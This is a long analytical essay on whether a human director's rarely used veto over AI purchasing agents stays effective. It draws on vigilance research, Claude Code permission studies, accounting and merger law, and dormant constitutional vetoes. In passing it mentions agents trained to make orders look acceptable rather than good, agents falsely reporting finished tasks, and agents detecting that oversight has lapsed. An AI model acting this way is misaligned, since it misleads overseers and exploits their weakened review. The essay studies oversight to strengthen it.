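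In human organizations, bosses sometimes have a good reason to leave subordinates alone. In Aghion and Tirole's model, a subordinate who expects the boss to overrule him puts less effort into finding good projects. Whether that applies to AI agents depends on how their developers trained them. If the agents search just as hard after a cancellation as before, the distributor gains less from a director who rarely intervenes.

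### Whether AI agents expect a veto

All of this assumes that the agents take the director into account. They might do so because of their training, their instructions or their reasoning about a particular order.

During training, a developer might reward agents for orders that human reviewers accept. The agents could then avoid typical reasons for rejection without considering the director at all. Their behavior would reflect the earlier reviewers' influence, which would remain the same if the director retired or changed preferences. Such training could also teach agents to make orders look acceptable, which is easier than making them good.

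Instructions can describe the actual director. An instruction such as "The director cancels any order that takes a supplier above 40%" works much like a president's veto threat, and the company can update it in a minute. It may be hard to tell whether the agents obey because they expect a cancellation or because they treat the sentence as a rule. The agents place the same orders either way, at least until the limit conflicts with a target they pursue more strongly.

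An agent that reasons its way to proposing 8 needs to know what the director wants, how often the director checks and what happens after a cancellation. The veto can deter such an agent because the agent can work these things out, but the same ability lets it notice that nobody has cancelled anything in 18 months and discover that the veto has become an empty threat.

The evidence from AI-run shops gives little reason to assume that AI agents anticipate vetoes. The agent that acted as chief executive of Anthropic's office shops turned down over a hundred of Claudius's requests to treat customers leniently. A proposer that knew what would pass and lost something when refused would have made few of those requests. Claudius may have misjudged the other agent or had nothing to lose by asking. The totals don't show whether its requests became more modest after a refusal, which would be better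 evidence of anticipation.

Agents may also forget past vetoes. Luna, the agent that ran the shop in San Francisco, lost track of an attendance policy it had written itself. An agent like that could just as easily forget that an order was cancelled months earlier. For a past veto to influence later orders, the company may have to remind the agents of it each time they buy.

Comparing the agents' orders is a more reliable check than asking them whether they considered the director, since agents in the live test by Shapira and colleagues sometimes reported finishing tasks that they hadn't. The distributor could run two copies of its agents on the same simulated quarter, and tell one that the director reviews every order and the other that nobody does. If the first proposes 8 and the second 10, the agents anticipate a veto when they believe someone will use it. The distributor would still have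 to find out what its working agents believe about this director. If both copies propose 10, the veto can reduce the distributor's orders only when the director uses it.

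## How a veto loses force while it stays on the books

If the agents don't anticipate a veto, it can stop a bad order only once the order reaches the director. Whether it does depends partly on the veto's *capacity*, which is whether it would work if used, and partly on the director's *propensity*, which is how likely they are to use it when there is good reason. In the earlier four-step calculation, the capacity is the 0.9 chance that a cancellation succeeds, and the propensity is 0.36, the product of the other three probabilities.

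A technician can check in an afternoon whether someone has the capacity to veto a decision. Their propensity to do so is harder to check, and it can fall to almost nothing while the rule, the software and the job description stay the same.

Disuse alone doesn't show that either has fallen. A fire extinguisher that has hung unused on a wall for ten years may still work perfectly. If it doesn't, something else has happened to it, such as a slow leak.

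### Hidden abilities and lost ones

Someone who swallows arsenic with its antidote survives, but the arsenic is still poisonous. Philosophers say that the antidote *masks* the poison's disposition to kill, because it blocks the effect without removing the disposition. Abilities can be masked too. A gymnast on a rocking boat can't manage a handstand, but still knows how to do one.

A *fink* removes a disposition just as it would take effect. *On Two Recent Defenses of The Simple Conditional Analysis of Disposition-Ascriptions* recounts David Lewis's example of a sorcerer who leaves a fragile glass alone until something is about to strike it, then protects it from breaking. The glass is fragile all along, yet it wouldn't break if struck. C. B. Martin had used a similar case to argue against the idea that "fragile" just means "would break if struck."

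A director who is answering messages during the review still has the ability to spot bad orders, but it is masked until they put the phone away. If they no longer know what bearings cost, they have lost part of the ability, and removing distractions won't restore it. An example of a fink would be a board that would suspend the director's access as soon as they tried to stop a large order. Until the director tries, the permission is real, and an auditor who inspects it will find nothing wrong.

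All three directors would let the same ruinous order through, but each problem needs a different fix. The company can remove a distraction in a day, but a director who has lost the skills of the trade needs months to relearn them. The board's interference may go unnoticed until the director tries to stop something important.

Habit is harder to classify, because philosophers disagree about whether part of a thing can mask that thing's own dispositions. If a director has good judgment but habitually approves orders without checking them, one could say that the habit masks the judgment or that the director is no longer disposed to veto anything. How easily the director would start using that judgment again matters more to the company. If one worried call from the warehouse would be enough, the veto has lost little of its force.

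### Why people miss rare things

In 2005, the psychologist Jeremy Wolfe and colleagues asked people to look for dangerous items in simulated baggage scans. *Comparing Breast Screening Protocols* reports that the miss rate rose four-fold when the share of bags containing such an item fell from 50% to 1%. Later experiments found the same effect when people searched for a letter T among Ls, and when the searchers were trained radiologists and airport security officers. *Individual differences predict low prevalence visual search performance* reports that people missed 40% or more of rare targets in some laboratory studies.

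How often each kind of target appears also matters. The Association for Psychological Science's *Super Rare Items Are Most Likely to Be Missed* describes a screening game with 78 kinds of illegal item. Players found 92% of the items that appeared more than 1% of the time, but only 27% of those that appeared less than 0.15% of the time. The study itself, *The ultra-rare-item effect* (2014), found that detection fell roughly with the logarithm of frequency. One bribed supplier in 72,000 orders would be about a hundred times rarer than the 0.15% cutoff.

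People might miss rare things because they become worse at telling them apart from harmless ones, or because they demand more evidence before reporting one. Psychologists call the ability to tell them apart *sensitivity* and the amount of evidence demanded the *criterion*. *The role of feedback in the low-prevalence effect* (Caruso, Fox and colleagues, 2026) pooled 62 comparisons from 29 publications. On average, rarity shifted the criterion by 1.8 standard deviations, a very large effect, and had no reliable effect on sensitivity. So people mostly keep the ability to recognize a bad case but become less likely to act on it.

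The size of the shift is less certain than its direction. Caruso and colleagues found that smaller studies reported larger shifts, which can mean that journals favored striking results. They also couldn't get usable data for more than half of the eligible comparisons. There are exceptions too. *Visual Search of Experts in Medical Image Reading* found no increase in misses for rare lesions, even among novices, perhaps because its task was fairly easy.

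Some of the shift is sensible. Suppose that passing a bad order and stopping a good one are equally harmful. If half of all orders are bad, the director should cancel whenever the evidence points even slightly towards "bad". If one order in a hundred is bad, the evidence has to favor "bad" by 99 to 1 before the director should cancel. But if passing a bad order does 99 times as much harm as stopping a good one, the director should again cancel on slight evidence. The director will demand stronger evidence without prompting when bad orders are rare, so the company has to make sure that the director also accepts weaker evidence when a bad order would do more harm.

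Feedback makes this harder. The criterion shift was about one standard deviation larger when people learned after every trial whether they had been right. A director whose deliveries keep arriving without trouble gets similar feedback, with about 130 small confirmations a day that leaving orders alone was correct.

Dewis, Hout and colleagues (2026) offer a simpler explanation in *Low prevalence targets are primarily missed due to mind wandering*. They had 60 people search for targets that appeared in 10% or 50% of trials, and attribute most misses of rare targets to wandering attention. If they are right, shorter review sessions should help more than reminders about the stakes.

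### Lost knowledge, rising costs and other people's habits

Professional training offers little protection against the effect of rarity. Caruso and colleagues found no reliable difference between professionals and novices in how far their criterion moved. A reviewer's knowledge of what a bad order looks like also goes out of date. A director who last negotiated with a supplier two years ago may mistake a 30% markup for ordinary inflation.

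Knowledge also matters after someone notices a problem. Anthropic's *Agentic coding and persistent returns to expertise* (2026) analyzed about 400,000 sessions in Claude Code, the company's tool for having an AI agent write and run software. Among sessions that ran into trouble, users who appeared to be novices at the task gave up without accomplishing anything 19% of the time, compared with 5–7% for everyone else. This suggests that stepping in usefully takes some command of the subject, although an AI model rated the users' expertise and the study didn't follow anyone whose expertise was fading.

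Stopping an order also gets more expensive as a company reorganizes around its agents. The distributor might cut its spare stock to three days' worth and let its last human buyer go. A director who weighs costs should cancel an order when

chance that it is bad × loss avoided > cost of stopping it.

If a bad order would lose $50,000 and a cancellation costs $500 in delay, a 1% suspicion that an order is bad is enough to justify cancelling it. Once a cancellation idles the warehouse and costs $20,000, the director needs to be at least 40% sure. A director who is as attentive and knowledgeable as before can therefore be right to let through orders they would have stopped a year earlier.

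Software teams are already reorganizing this way. Anthropic's *Running auto mode in production* describes an engineer, Martin Emde, whose work used to stall while an agent waited for access to folders. His work now runs without interruption, and some jobs run with nobody present. If the team brought back the approvals, someone would have to be there to give them.

Sienicki and Sienicki (2026) describe the same process on a much larger scale in *How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?*. They think delegation and dependence could gradually reduce meaningful human agency without any single disaster. They add that delegation alone doesn't cause this, since people may keep effective decision rights and ways to replace the system. At the distributor, a clerk who can still order by phone would limit the disruption a veto causes.

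Other people's habits can weaken the director's capacity to veto, even if the director doesn't change. If nobody has cancelled an order in 18 months, a supplier has no reason to hold shipments for the full 24 hours. A warehouse clerk who has never seen a cancellation may mistake one for a glitch and enter the order again. The agents may stop allowing for a veto in their plans. In constitutional politics, a veto can also lose legitimacy when it goes unused for a long time.

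### One dangerous command per session

The closest experiment to the director's situation is one that Anthropic used to justify a change to Claude Code. In manual mode, the tool shows a *permission prompt* before it runs most commands, and the user approves or refuses. In August 2026, Anthropic announced that many customers would be switched by default to auto mode, in which a second AI model does this checking. The announcement, *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026), reports how well people did the checking.

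A research vendor recruited 1,053 paid professional testers for a coding study. They worked in a test environment, not on their own projects, and knew they were being evaluated but not on what. Partway through each session, a clearly dangerous command replaced the text of one permission prompt. If the tester approved it, nothing dangerous ran, because only the text had changed.

Every tester could see the command and had a working veto, but only 143 of them (13.6%) refused it. The refusal rate was about 17% early in a session and about 5% after 50 or more earlier prompts.

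In ordinary use, people approve 97% of permission prompts. Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode*, from earlier in the year, reported 93%. Neither figure proves carelessness, since a perfect reviewer would approve 99% of commands if only 1% were dangerous. The swapped commands are much better evidence because people should have refused them.

By June 2026, almost half of active command-line users had also written a standing rule that let some commands run without a prompt, and many of these rules were broad enough to allow nearly anything. A quarter of interactive sessions started with permission checks switched off. Users had no veto over commands that ran this way, although they could restore it by changing a setting.

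The same users reject 39% of the *plans* that the agent proposes before it starts work, so they haven't become passive in general. Anthropic found that people make about 70% of the decisions about what to do in a session, but only 20% of those about how to do it, so they are more likely to have a view about a plan than about a command. They also lose little by rejecting a plan, since the agent can write another. And if four plans in ten need changing, users have reason to keep looking for problems. A director might likewise exercise more judgment over one purchasing plan a month than over 4,000 orders.

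The testers in the study had no files of their own to lose, and people protecting their own work might read more carefully. But the testers also knew that someone was watching, which should have made them more careful than usual.

Anthropic also had a product change to defend, and a low human score helped its case. Auto mode blocked 89% of the same commands. But the company had earlier reported that the checking model missed 17% of 52 real cases of an agent overstepping its instructions, and warned that it was no replacement for careful human review of high-stakes systems. The August study measured typical reviewers, so it doesn't contradict that warning. Anthropic's data from real use also favored auto mode. Among sessions flagged by its safety systems, 6.3% of those with manual approval contained serious harm that the user hadn't explicitly asked for, compared with 2.4% in auto mode. However,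 users chose their own mode, so the two groups may have differed in other ways.

The fall from 17% to 5% is the weakest part of the evidence. Each tester saw only one dangerous command, so the comparison is between people who saw it early and different people who saw it late. Those who had already answered 50 prompts may have been people who click quickly, or may have had tasks that needed more commands. One could attribute the whole drop to the prompts only if chance decided who saw the command late and the sessions were otherwise alike. Fatigue is still the most natural explanation for much of the drop.

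In the study, these reviewers would also have added little to an automatic check. The model blocked 800 commands that the tester approved, and testers refused six that the model allowed. Using both would have stopped 943 of the 1,053 commands (89.6%), compared with 937 (89.0%) for the model alone. If the two had made their mistakes independently, testers would have caught about 16 of the 116 commands the model missed. They caught only six, so testers tended to miss the same commands as the model.

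### Experienced users who interrupt more

Anthropic's *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice* (2026), from six months earlier, gives more reason for hope. It found that people with fewer than 50 sessions let Claude Code run without any approvals in about 20% of sessions, and that by 750 sessions the share was over 40%. But experienced users also interrupted the agent more often while it was working, in about 9% of turns (a turn is one stretch of work by the agent), compared with 5% for new users.

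Anthropic concludes that they had switched from approving each step to watching and stepping in when something went wrong. The company describes effective oversight as "being in a position to intervene when it matters", which is very close to Frankfurt's description of the coasting driver. If this is right, refusals can fall while supervision improves, and a person who stops vetoing single steps hasn't necessarily given up control.

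An interruption isn't always a veto, though. In a sample of 500,000 interruptions, 32% supplied missing technical context or corrections, and 17% happened because the agent was slow, stuck or doing too much. Some people interrupted because they already had what they needed. If those shares hold for experienced users, such users correct the agent in roughly 3% of turns. The Decoder's *AI agents are thriving in software development but barely exist anywhere else* gave a less generous reading, that these users grant more freedom but don't intervene much more often.

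Anthropic lists other explanations for the trend. Experienced users may take on harder tasks that need more input, and new users have less need to interrupt because they start with a setting that makes them approve each action. Among Anthropic's staff, interventions per session fell from 5.4 to 3.3 over a few months, while the agent's success on the hardest tasks doubled.

The two studies measured different things, so both can be right. Someone can be good at noticing that an agent is heading the wrong way and still approve one terrible command. Software also suits this kind of supervision, because people can run a program and see whether it works. The director often can't tell that a gasket is defective or a supplier is dishonest until long after the 24 hours end.

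### Seeded tests

A *seeded test* gives a reviewer a deliberately bad proposal, made harmless in advance, to see whether they stop it. Airports have done this for years with software that adds a fake gun or bomb to the X-ray image of a real bag, then notifies the screener that it was a test.

*Reducing the low-prevalence effect with probe trials* (Becker, Rodriguez and colleagues, 2026) tested whether seeding also makes people better at finding real targets. Students searched for a T among Ls, with a T in 10% of ordinary trials. Mixing in 50 extra trials that all contained a T, each followed by feedback, raised detection in the ordinary trials without raising false alarms. A later experiment suggested that this worked mainly because targets came to seem more common. That fits with the finding that feedback after *every* trial worsens detection, since people mostly learn from it how rare the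 targets are.

However, the experiment added enough extra trials to raise the overall share with a target from 10% to 25%. The distributor would have to add about 43 bad orders a day to the usual 130 to reach 25%. One seeded order a day would bring the share to less than 1%, a level at which people in Wolfe's experiment missed many targets. There is also some evidence against seeding. *Comparing Breast Screening Protocols* found that it did no better than having two people read each scan. Wolfe and colleagues tried seven remedies for missed targets, and the only one that worked, bursts of frequent targets with feedback, also produced more false alarms.

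At a rate that a company could tolerate, seeding is therefore more useful for measuring the director than for improving them. Suppose the director has a chance *m* of missing a seeded order. The chance of catching 60 in a row is

(1 − *m*)⁶⁰,

which is 0.046 when *m* is 5%. A director who missed one bad order in twenty would have less than a 5% chance of a perfect score. So if the director catches all 60, the company can say with 95% confidence that the miss rate is below about 5%. Reviewers like Anthropic's testers would catch about eight.

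Eighteen months without a veto provides no comparable evidence that the director can catch bad orders. Only the bad orders among the 72,000 test that ability, and nobody knows how many there were. Another year without a veto wouldn't help. The log does show that the director seldom cancels good orders, but it would show the same if the director's post were vacant.

The 5% figure holds only for orders like the seeded ones. If 30 had absurd quantities and 30 had dangerous contract clauses, a perfect score would show only that the miss rate for each kind is below about 10%. The figure also holds only if the director can't recognize a test by, say, an unfamiliar supplier code. At one a week, 60 tests take 14 months, and by then the director may be less attentive than when the first tests were run.

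### Drills, rotation, expiry dates and silence as refusal

Stopping a seeded order costs nothing, so the test can't show whether the director would accept a $20,000 delay. To find that out, the distributor could run a drill in which it halts its agents for one day and has people buy by hand. The drill would also show how expensive stopping had become and whether anyone still knew how to buy a bearing, and it might show whether the board would allow a halt. Drills are so disruptive that most companies would run them once or twice a year at most.

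Rotating reviewers addresses fatigue but can't do much about rarity. Even if the prompts caused the whole decline in Anthropic's study, a reviewer who was always fresh would catch only 17% of dangerous commands, and two working independently would catch 31%. Rotation can also lose knowledge, since a new reviewer may not know that 600 bearings is too many in April.

An expiry date works better on the agents' authority than on the veto. If the veto lapsed after a year of disuse, the company's records would be more accurate, but the company would have no way to stop a bad order. If the agents' authority to buy lapsed every three months, the director would have to look at the supplier shares and renew it. The director could start approving renewals reflexively too, but at four times a year, each renewal has a better chance of getting the attention that users give to plans. Auto mode similarly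 suspends users' broad standing rules while it is on, so an old permission can't let a dangerous command skip the check.

The company could also switch to requiring approval for each order, so that an order goes ahead only if someone says yes. This works well when the reviewer is absent, since purchasing stops and somebody will soon ask why. It would do little about a reviewer who isn't paying attention, because Anthropic's testers worked under the same rule and approved 86% of the dangerous commands.

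It would work better if far fewer orders reached the director. Suppose one order in a thousand is bad, and the company installs a screen that flags 89% of bad orders and 0.4% of good ones, rates taken from two of Anthropic's tests of its own checker. Of 4,000 orders a month, the screen would flag about 20, including three or four of the four bad ones. About 18% of the orders the director sees would then be bad, up from 0.1%. The director could give each flagged order half an hour, and the company could safely treat silence as a no for all of them. But roughly one bad order in nine would never reach the director, so the company should send its seeded orders through the screen as well.

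### Whether a practice veto keeps the real one alive

Suppose the director cancels one ordinary order on the first Monday of every month to keep the veto in use. This protects the capacity to veto quite well, since it tests the button and reminds the supplier and the warehouse that cancellations happen. But the director could do it without reading a single order, so it doesn't maintain the propensity to veto for a reason. It might also do harm, because agents that try to learn from an arbitrary cancellation will learn something false about what the director wants.

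Stopping a seeded order is better practice, since the order has a real fault to find, but the benefit may be narrow. In another experiment, Becker and colleagues had people look for two letters and seeded only one of them. People got better at detecting that letter but not the other. In a similar experiment, eye tracking showed that people looked first at shapes resembling the letter they had seen most often in the seeded trials, which may explain the difference. A director who practices on absurd quantities might therefore get better at checking quantities but not at noticing forced labor.

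How far this applies to purchasing is an open question. By design, the letters shared no features, whereas bad orders may have something in common, such as a supplier nobody can vouch for. Becker and colleagues think that varied examples from one category, such as guns, knives and bombs, might improve detection of weapons in general, but nobody has shown this yet.

The company can make the practice more useful by asking the director to write one line about why they stopped each order. Suppose the seeded fault was a factory's labor record. If the director writes "factory failed its last labor inspection", they stopped the order because of the fault. If they write "looked like one of the tests", they stopped it because of something that no real order will have.

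## Unused vetoes in company law and constitutions

A company can use seeded orders to test whether its own director is paying attention. Accountants and competition regulators have to decide who controls a business without such a test, often before the person with the power has had a chance to use it. Under both international accounting rules and European Union merger rules, an unused power can count as control, but the two sets of rules differ on whether a veto is the right kind of power.

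### Control in company accounts

A company that controls another must include the other's assets, debts and profits in its own accounts. Companies in more than a hundred countries apply the test for control in the IFRS Foundation's *International Financial Reporting Standard 10 Consolidated Financial Statements* (IFRS 10, 2011). An investor controls a business if it has power over the business, gains or loses depending on how the business does, and can use its power to affect those gains or losses. Power means having rights that give the investor the current ability to direct the activities that significantly affect the business's results, which can include purchasing.

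The investor need not have exercised these rights to have power. In one of the standard's examples, an investor holds 40% of the votes in a company and has a contractual right to appoint and dismiss its managers and set their pay. That investor has power, and accountants must ignore whether it has ever used the right and how likely it is to do so. Like the master who never interferes, it has power just by being able to act.

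A signed contract alone doesn't give the holder capacity, because the holder must also have the "practical ability" to exercise the right. IFRS 10 lists barriers that can prevent this, including penalties that would deter the holder, conditions that narrowly limit the timing, and an inability to get the necessary information. A cancel button that doesn't work fails this test, and a working one might fail too if the director can't find out who owns a supplier or what the bearings cost elsewhere.

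The right must also be usable when the decision has to be made. Suppose shareholders can change a company's policy only at a meeting, which takes at least 30 days to call. Someone who has agreed to buy a majority of the shares in 25 days already has power, because the purchase will go through before anyone can hold a meeting, but someone whose purchase completes in six months does not. A right to cancel an order would also fail this test if the cancellation reached the supplier after the goods had shipped.

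Some rights pass all these tests but still don't give their holder power because they are *protective*, meaning that they concern fundamental changes to a business or apply only in exceptional circumstances. For example, a bank that can forbid a borrower to take certain large risks has a protective right, but it doesn't run the borrower's business. The power that Andon Labs' co-founder described, to step in if the agent Luna did something illegal or unethical, also sounds protective. The stronger evidence that the lab controls the shop is that it supplied the money and could replace Luna.

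A protective right can later count toward control. In 2013, the committee that interprets these accounting standards concluded that accountants must reassess who controls a borrower when it breaks the terms of its loan and the lender can start using rights it had held in reserve.

### The director as an investor

IFRS 10 is about investors, whereas a salaried director uses the company's rights on its behalf. To apply the standard, suppose the distributor moves its purchasing into a separate company, and the director invests in that company, takes a share of its profits, and keeps the 24-hour veto.

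This veto is more than protective because it applies to ordinary orders in normal circumstances. But the director can't make the company buy anything. Under IFRS 10, a right to block ordinary decisions can prevent someone else from having control, even if its holder can't initiate a decision. The director's veto would probably stop another investor from claiming sole control of purchasing, but it wouldn't give the director control.

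The director has a better claim to control purchasing if they also chose the AI agents, can rewrite their instructions and can replace them. When an investor delegates decisions to someone who acts on its behalf, IFRS 10 treats the investor as still holding the right to make them. The standard was written for people and companies, but the reasoning applies easily to software. On this approach, the director controls purchasing because they delegated it and can take it back, even if they have no right to cancel single orders.

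One of the standard's examples seems to support a stronger claim for the veto. In it, a company's only assets are debts owed by its customers. As long as they pay, the company just collects the money and passes it on. The only decisions that affect its results arise when a customer defaults, so whoever has the right to manage defaults has power over the company, even if no customer has ever defaulted. A director who steps in only when something goes wrong might appear to be in the same position.

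The example works only if everything before the default is settled in advance. The distributor's agents choose suppliers, quantities and prices every day, and those choices affect its profits even when nothing goes wrong. If they only reordered a fixed list of parts at fixed prices from the same suppliers, the director who handled the exceptions would have a much stronger claim to control purchasing.

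### A veto as control in EU merger law

European regulators need to know who controls a company because a deal counts as a merger only if control changes hands. The European Commission's *EU Competition Law* (2014), a collection of the merger rules, defines control as the possibility of exercising "decisive influence". Nobody has to show that the holder has used this influence or ever will, but the possibility must be effective.

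Under these rules, a veto can be enough to give control. Suppose one shareholder has half the votes in a company and several others share the rest. That shareholder can't impose decisions alone, but can create a deadlock by blocking strategic ones. The Commission calls this *negative sole control*. When several owners can each block such decisions, they have joint control. Their vetoes typically cover the budget, the business plan, major investments or the appointment of senior managers, and a veto over just one of these may be enough. An owner can have joint control without helping to run the company day to day, provided it keeps a real possibility of contesting the other owners' decisions.

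Under the same rules, a veto can give its holder joint control only if it concerns strategy, senior managers, the budget or the business plan. The director's power to cancel any of the 72,000 orders for bearings and gaskets therefore doesn't give the director joint control. A veto over the annual purchasing budget might, although the director could use it only once a year.

One could object that purchasing is most of what a distributor does. The Commission partly allows for this, since it accepts that a veto over technology can help to establish control in an industry where technology is crucial. By analogy, a veto over a distributor's choice of main supplier might be strategic, but a veto over a single routine order of gaskets would not be.

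The Commission's treatment of business plans also helps to assess the agenda that Baum and colleagues want people to write for their AI agents. A veto over a business plan may confer control on its own if the plan sets out detailed aims and the measures to achieve them, but it is only one factor if the plan contains just general declarations. Likewise, a director who can reject an agenda to "buy responsibly" has much less influence than one who can reject an agenda that limits any supplier's share to 40%.

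Applied to the director as an investor in the purchasing company, the two sets of rules give roughly these results:

| The director's power | IFRS 10 | EU merger control |
|---|---|---|
| Cancel any order within 24 hours, and reads them all | Blocks others' control, but doesn't give control | Not control |
| Cancel any order within 24 hours, but never looks | Same result | Not control |
| Cancel any order, but the button is dead | No practical ability | Not control |
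| Cancel orders only in an emergency | Protective right | Not control |
| Veto the purchasing budget and detailed plan | Blocks others' control, but doesn't give control | Control |
| Choose, instruct and replace the AI agents | Control | Control |

The answers differ mainly because the rules have different purposes. People who read a company's accounts want to know which businesses the company directs with their money at stake, and under IFRS 10 only one investor can control a business. Regulators want to know whether a deal will change how companies compete. If two rivals have to agree on the budget of a business they both own, each can influence the business even if neither can direct it alone. Regulators can also use a broad definition because a finding of control only makes a review possible and doesn't by itself forbid the deal. The Commission notes that "control" may mean something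 different in other areas of law, so neither definition settles whether a human controls an organization that AI agents run.

Both sets of rules treat a director who reads every order the same as one who never reads any. This is reasonable for investors, because regulators usually assess a deal before the buyer has had a chance to use its new rights, so there is no record to examine. Investors also have money at stake, but a salaried director may not, and a company can test a director who has been in place for 18 months.

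Even the rules for investors take some account of how likely a right is to be used. Under IFRS 10, a right can be disregarded if a penalty would deter its holder from using it, so a cancellation that cost the director $20,000 personally might not be a real option. The Commission also considers likelihood of use when one owner has a *casting vote*, which lets that owner break a tie. A casting vote normally gives its holder sole control, but the owners can still have joint control if they depend on each other so much that the holder is unlikely to use it.

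### Vetoes tried after long disuse

Definitions of control don't reveal what happens when someone finally uses a dormant veto. Constitutional history offers a few examples.

In Belgium, a bill needs the king's signature to become law. In late March 1990, King Baudouin, a devout Catholic, told the prime minister that his conscience would not allow him to sign a bill legalizing abortion in some circumstances. No Belgian king had refused a law in living memory. Baudouin asked the government and parliament to find a legal solution that respected both his conscience and democracy, and wasn't trying to stop the bill. The ministers then declared him unable to reign, under a clause that Belgium had used when the Germans held his father captive in the Second World War. They signed the law themselves, and parliament restored the king on April 5, about two days after he had stepped aside.

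Luxembourg's Grand Duke Henri announced in December 2008 that he would not approve a law permitting euthanasia. With Henri's agreement, parliament amended the constitution. Since March 2009, the grand duke has had to formally proclaim laws but has had no power to approve or reject them. The euthanasia law took effect that same month.

The British government was more successful in Scotland. Section 35 of the Scotland Act 1998, the law that created the Scottish Parliament, allows a UK minister to block a Scottish bill under certain conditions. No minister used it until January 17, 2023, when the Scottish secretary, Alister Jack, blocked a bill that would have made it easier for people to change their legal gender. The Scottish Parliament had passed the bill 86 to 39 less than four weeks earlier. The Scottish government challenged the veto in court, lost in December 2023 and chose not to appeal.

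A British monarch last refused to approve a bill in 1708, when Queen Anne, on her ministers' advice, rejected one that would have set up a militia in Scotland. Vermeule (2013) notes in *Conventions in Court* that, by an unwritten rule, the monarch now acts only on ministers' advice. If a king refused a bill today, the decision would therefore probably be the government's. In 2019, some lawyers suggested that ministers could use the veto against a Brexit bill they opposed, but the ministers didn't try.

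Canada's federal government can *disallow*, or cancel, a provincial law within a year. It did so 112 times, most recently in 1943, when it canceled an Alberta law that restricted land sales to enemy aliens and to Hutterites, a religious community that farms collectively. The power is still in the constitution, but it fell out of use despite frequent early use. This is partly because courts now do much of the same job, since they can strike down provincial laws that exceed the provinces' powers or violate people's rights. A director's veto could fall out of use in the same way if the company installs a good automatic check, and little would be lost as long as the check catches what the director would have caught.

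### How an unused power decays

Some legal systems recognize *desuetude*, the doctrine that a law becomes invalid after long disuse. Suber's *Amendment by Desuetude* says the doctrine is common in continental Europe, but that Scotland's is the only English-speaking system to recognize it. American courts officially reject it. In one case, a court convicted a man under a law against plotting to destroy property abroad, which nobody had used in the half-century since its passage, but the court treated the long disuse as relevant to whether the prosecution was fair.

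Constitutional provisions can also work after long disuse. The US Constitution always allowed special state conventions to ratify an amendment, but the states first used this method after more than 140 years, to repeal Prohibition in 1933. In 1910, the lawyer Arthur Machen argued that the Fifteenth Amendment, which forbids racial discrimination in voting, was void, partly because nobody had enforced it in the 40 years since its adoption, but the Supreme Court enforced it five years later.

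Disuse can still make a power harder to use in practice. The states can also ask Congress to call a national convention to propose amendments, but they have never succeeded in getting one. Suber thinks that the power is still valid but that people hesitate to use it because nobody knows how a convention would work and the consequences could be serious. Much of that uncertainty exists because no convention has been held. A director who has never cancelled a large order may hesitate for the same reason, since nobody knows whether the supplier will charge a fee or which customers will go without parts.

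Vermeule has also written about the *atrophy* of constitutional powers, in which a power can become unusable because nobody uses it. His account of conventions suggests how this could happen. A *convention* is an unwritten political rule that people regularly follow and feel obliged to follow. Regularity alone isn't enough. American presidents pardon a turkey every Thanksgiving, but Vermeule doubts that anyone sensible would be outraged if a president stopped. Using a power that people merely happen not to use would be surprising, but once they come to think that using it would be wrong, its holder can expect retaliation.

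People may follow a rule against using a veto because they fear the consequences of breaking it or because they sincerely accept it. Vermeule adds that some accept it so deeply that breaking it never occurs to them. An observer often can't tell which explanation applies. A director who never cancels an order might fear a row with the sales team, believe that good managers trust the agents, or have forgotten that cancelling is an option. Reassurance from the board would help the director who fears a row but not the one who has forgotten.

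Conventions can also break suddenly. From Thomas Jefferson onwards, presidents sent their annual message to Congress in writing, until Woodrow Wilson delivered it in person. Now presidents are expected to appear. Franklin Roosevelt broke the convention against a third term by winning one in 1940, but a constitutional amendment turned that convention into law in 1951. We can't predict from a long tradition of restraint whether breaking it will create a new convention or lead to a formal rule restoring the old one.

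A power in *disuse* has gone unused but is still available. *Constitutional Disuse or Desuetude* (Albert, 2014) describes a constitutional provision as falling into *desuetude* when political actors knowingly leave it unused for a long time and publicly repudiate it, so that it no longer binds them. Canada's disallowance power is a good candidate for desuetude. The distributor's empty log is evidence of disuse at most. If the chief executive told the staff, "We don't second-guess the agents here," and nobody objected, the veto would be much closer to desuetude.

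But a rule can also lapse without anyone deciding to drop it. *Forget Me Not* (2026), by the legal scholar Leonid Sirota, introduces an article on three Canadian constitutional conventions that politicians are ignoring. They concern the appointment of the chief justice, the neutrality of the civil service and the choice of prime minister when no party has a majority. Sirota blames populist pressure and institutional amnesia. According to the article, public protest, an official manual and enforcement by the courts are each unlikely to be a fully effective remedy.

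Sirota also shows how unreliable memory can be. Newly appointed Canadian ministers once had to resign from the legislature and win their seats back. Sirota had assumed this was a forgotten convention, but found it was a law, which the legislature later repealed. One of the article's anonymous reviewers then made the same mistake. At a company where managers change every few years, people could easily be just as confused about whether the board withdrew the director's veto or everyone stopped mentioning it.

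### Why the Scottish veto worked

The length of disuse doesn't explain the results very well. Section 35 had gone unused for about 24 years, but the American ratifying conventions worked after a much longer gap.

Legitimacy explains more, because Baudouin and Henri were unelected and put their own consciences against the votes of elected parliaments, while Jack belonged to an elected government. But the Scottish Parliament was elected too, so this can't be the whole explanation. Jack also based the veto on the bill's effect on equality law across Great Britain, a concern that the law had assigned to UK ministers. Few people in Belgium or Luxembourg still thought it was a monarch's job to judge whether abortion or euthanasia should be legal.

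Section 35 also sets written conditions for its use. One ground for using it is that a bill changes the law on matters reserved to the UK Parliament and the minister has reasonable grounds to believe that the change would harm how that law works. The minister has four weeks to act and must give reasons. These conditions made it easier to defend the veto as an ordinary use of the law, and gave the judge specific requirements to check. The monarchs' power to refuse a law had no such conditions, so a monarch who refused one law implicitly claimed the right to judge any law.

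A trigger doesn't ensure that anyone will act, though. Under the Fourteenth Amendment to the US Constitution, a state that improperly restricts voting "shall" lose some of its representation in Congress. Suber points out that states have often broken this rule and that nobody has ever imposed the penalty.

Support from the courts helped in Scotland, where the judgment ended the dispute, but it doesn't guarantee that a power will stay in use. Canada's Supreme Court confirmed in 1938 that the disallowance power was still valid, and the government stopped using it five years later. A power can also continue without court support. Congress used to write into laws a right to cancel particular executive branch decisions, known as the *legislative veto*. The Supreme Court struck it down in 1983, but the Foundation for American Innovation's *Dead Letter, Live Practice* (2025) argues that it never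 really disappeared. An agency that depends on Congress for money has good reason to respect its objections even if they have no legal force.

How easily others could get around the veto best explains the three attempts. Belgium's ministers did so in about two days and Luxembourg's parliament in a few months. The Scottish Parliament had no power to repeal section 35, so its supporters had to persuade a court, and the UK government backed the minister. Legitimacy matters partly because people are more willing to go around a veto they consider improper.

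### What carries over to a company

Suppose the director cancels an order for the first time in 18 months. The sales manager has already promised the bearings to a customer and complains to the chief executive, who reinstates the order that afternoon. The button worked and the agents did not resist, but the director is now in much the same position as Baudouin. A technician testing the button would not have foreseen this. The company should decide in advance who can overrule a cancellation, and perhaps reserve that power for the full board.

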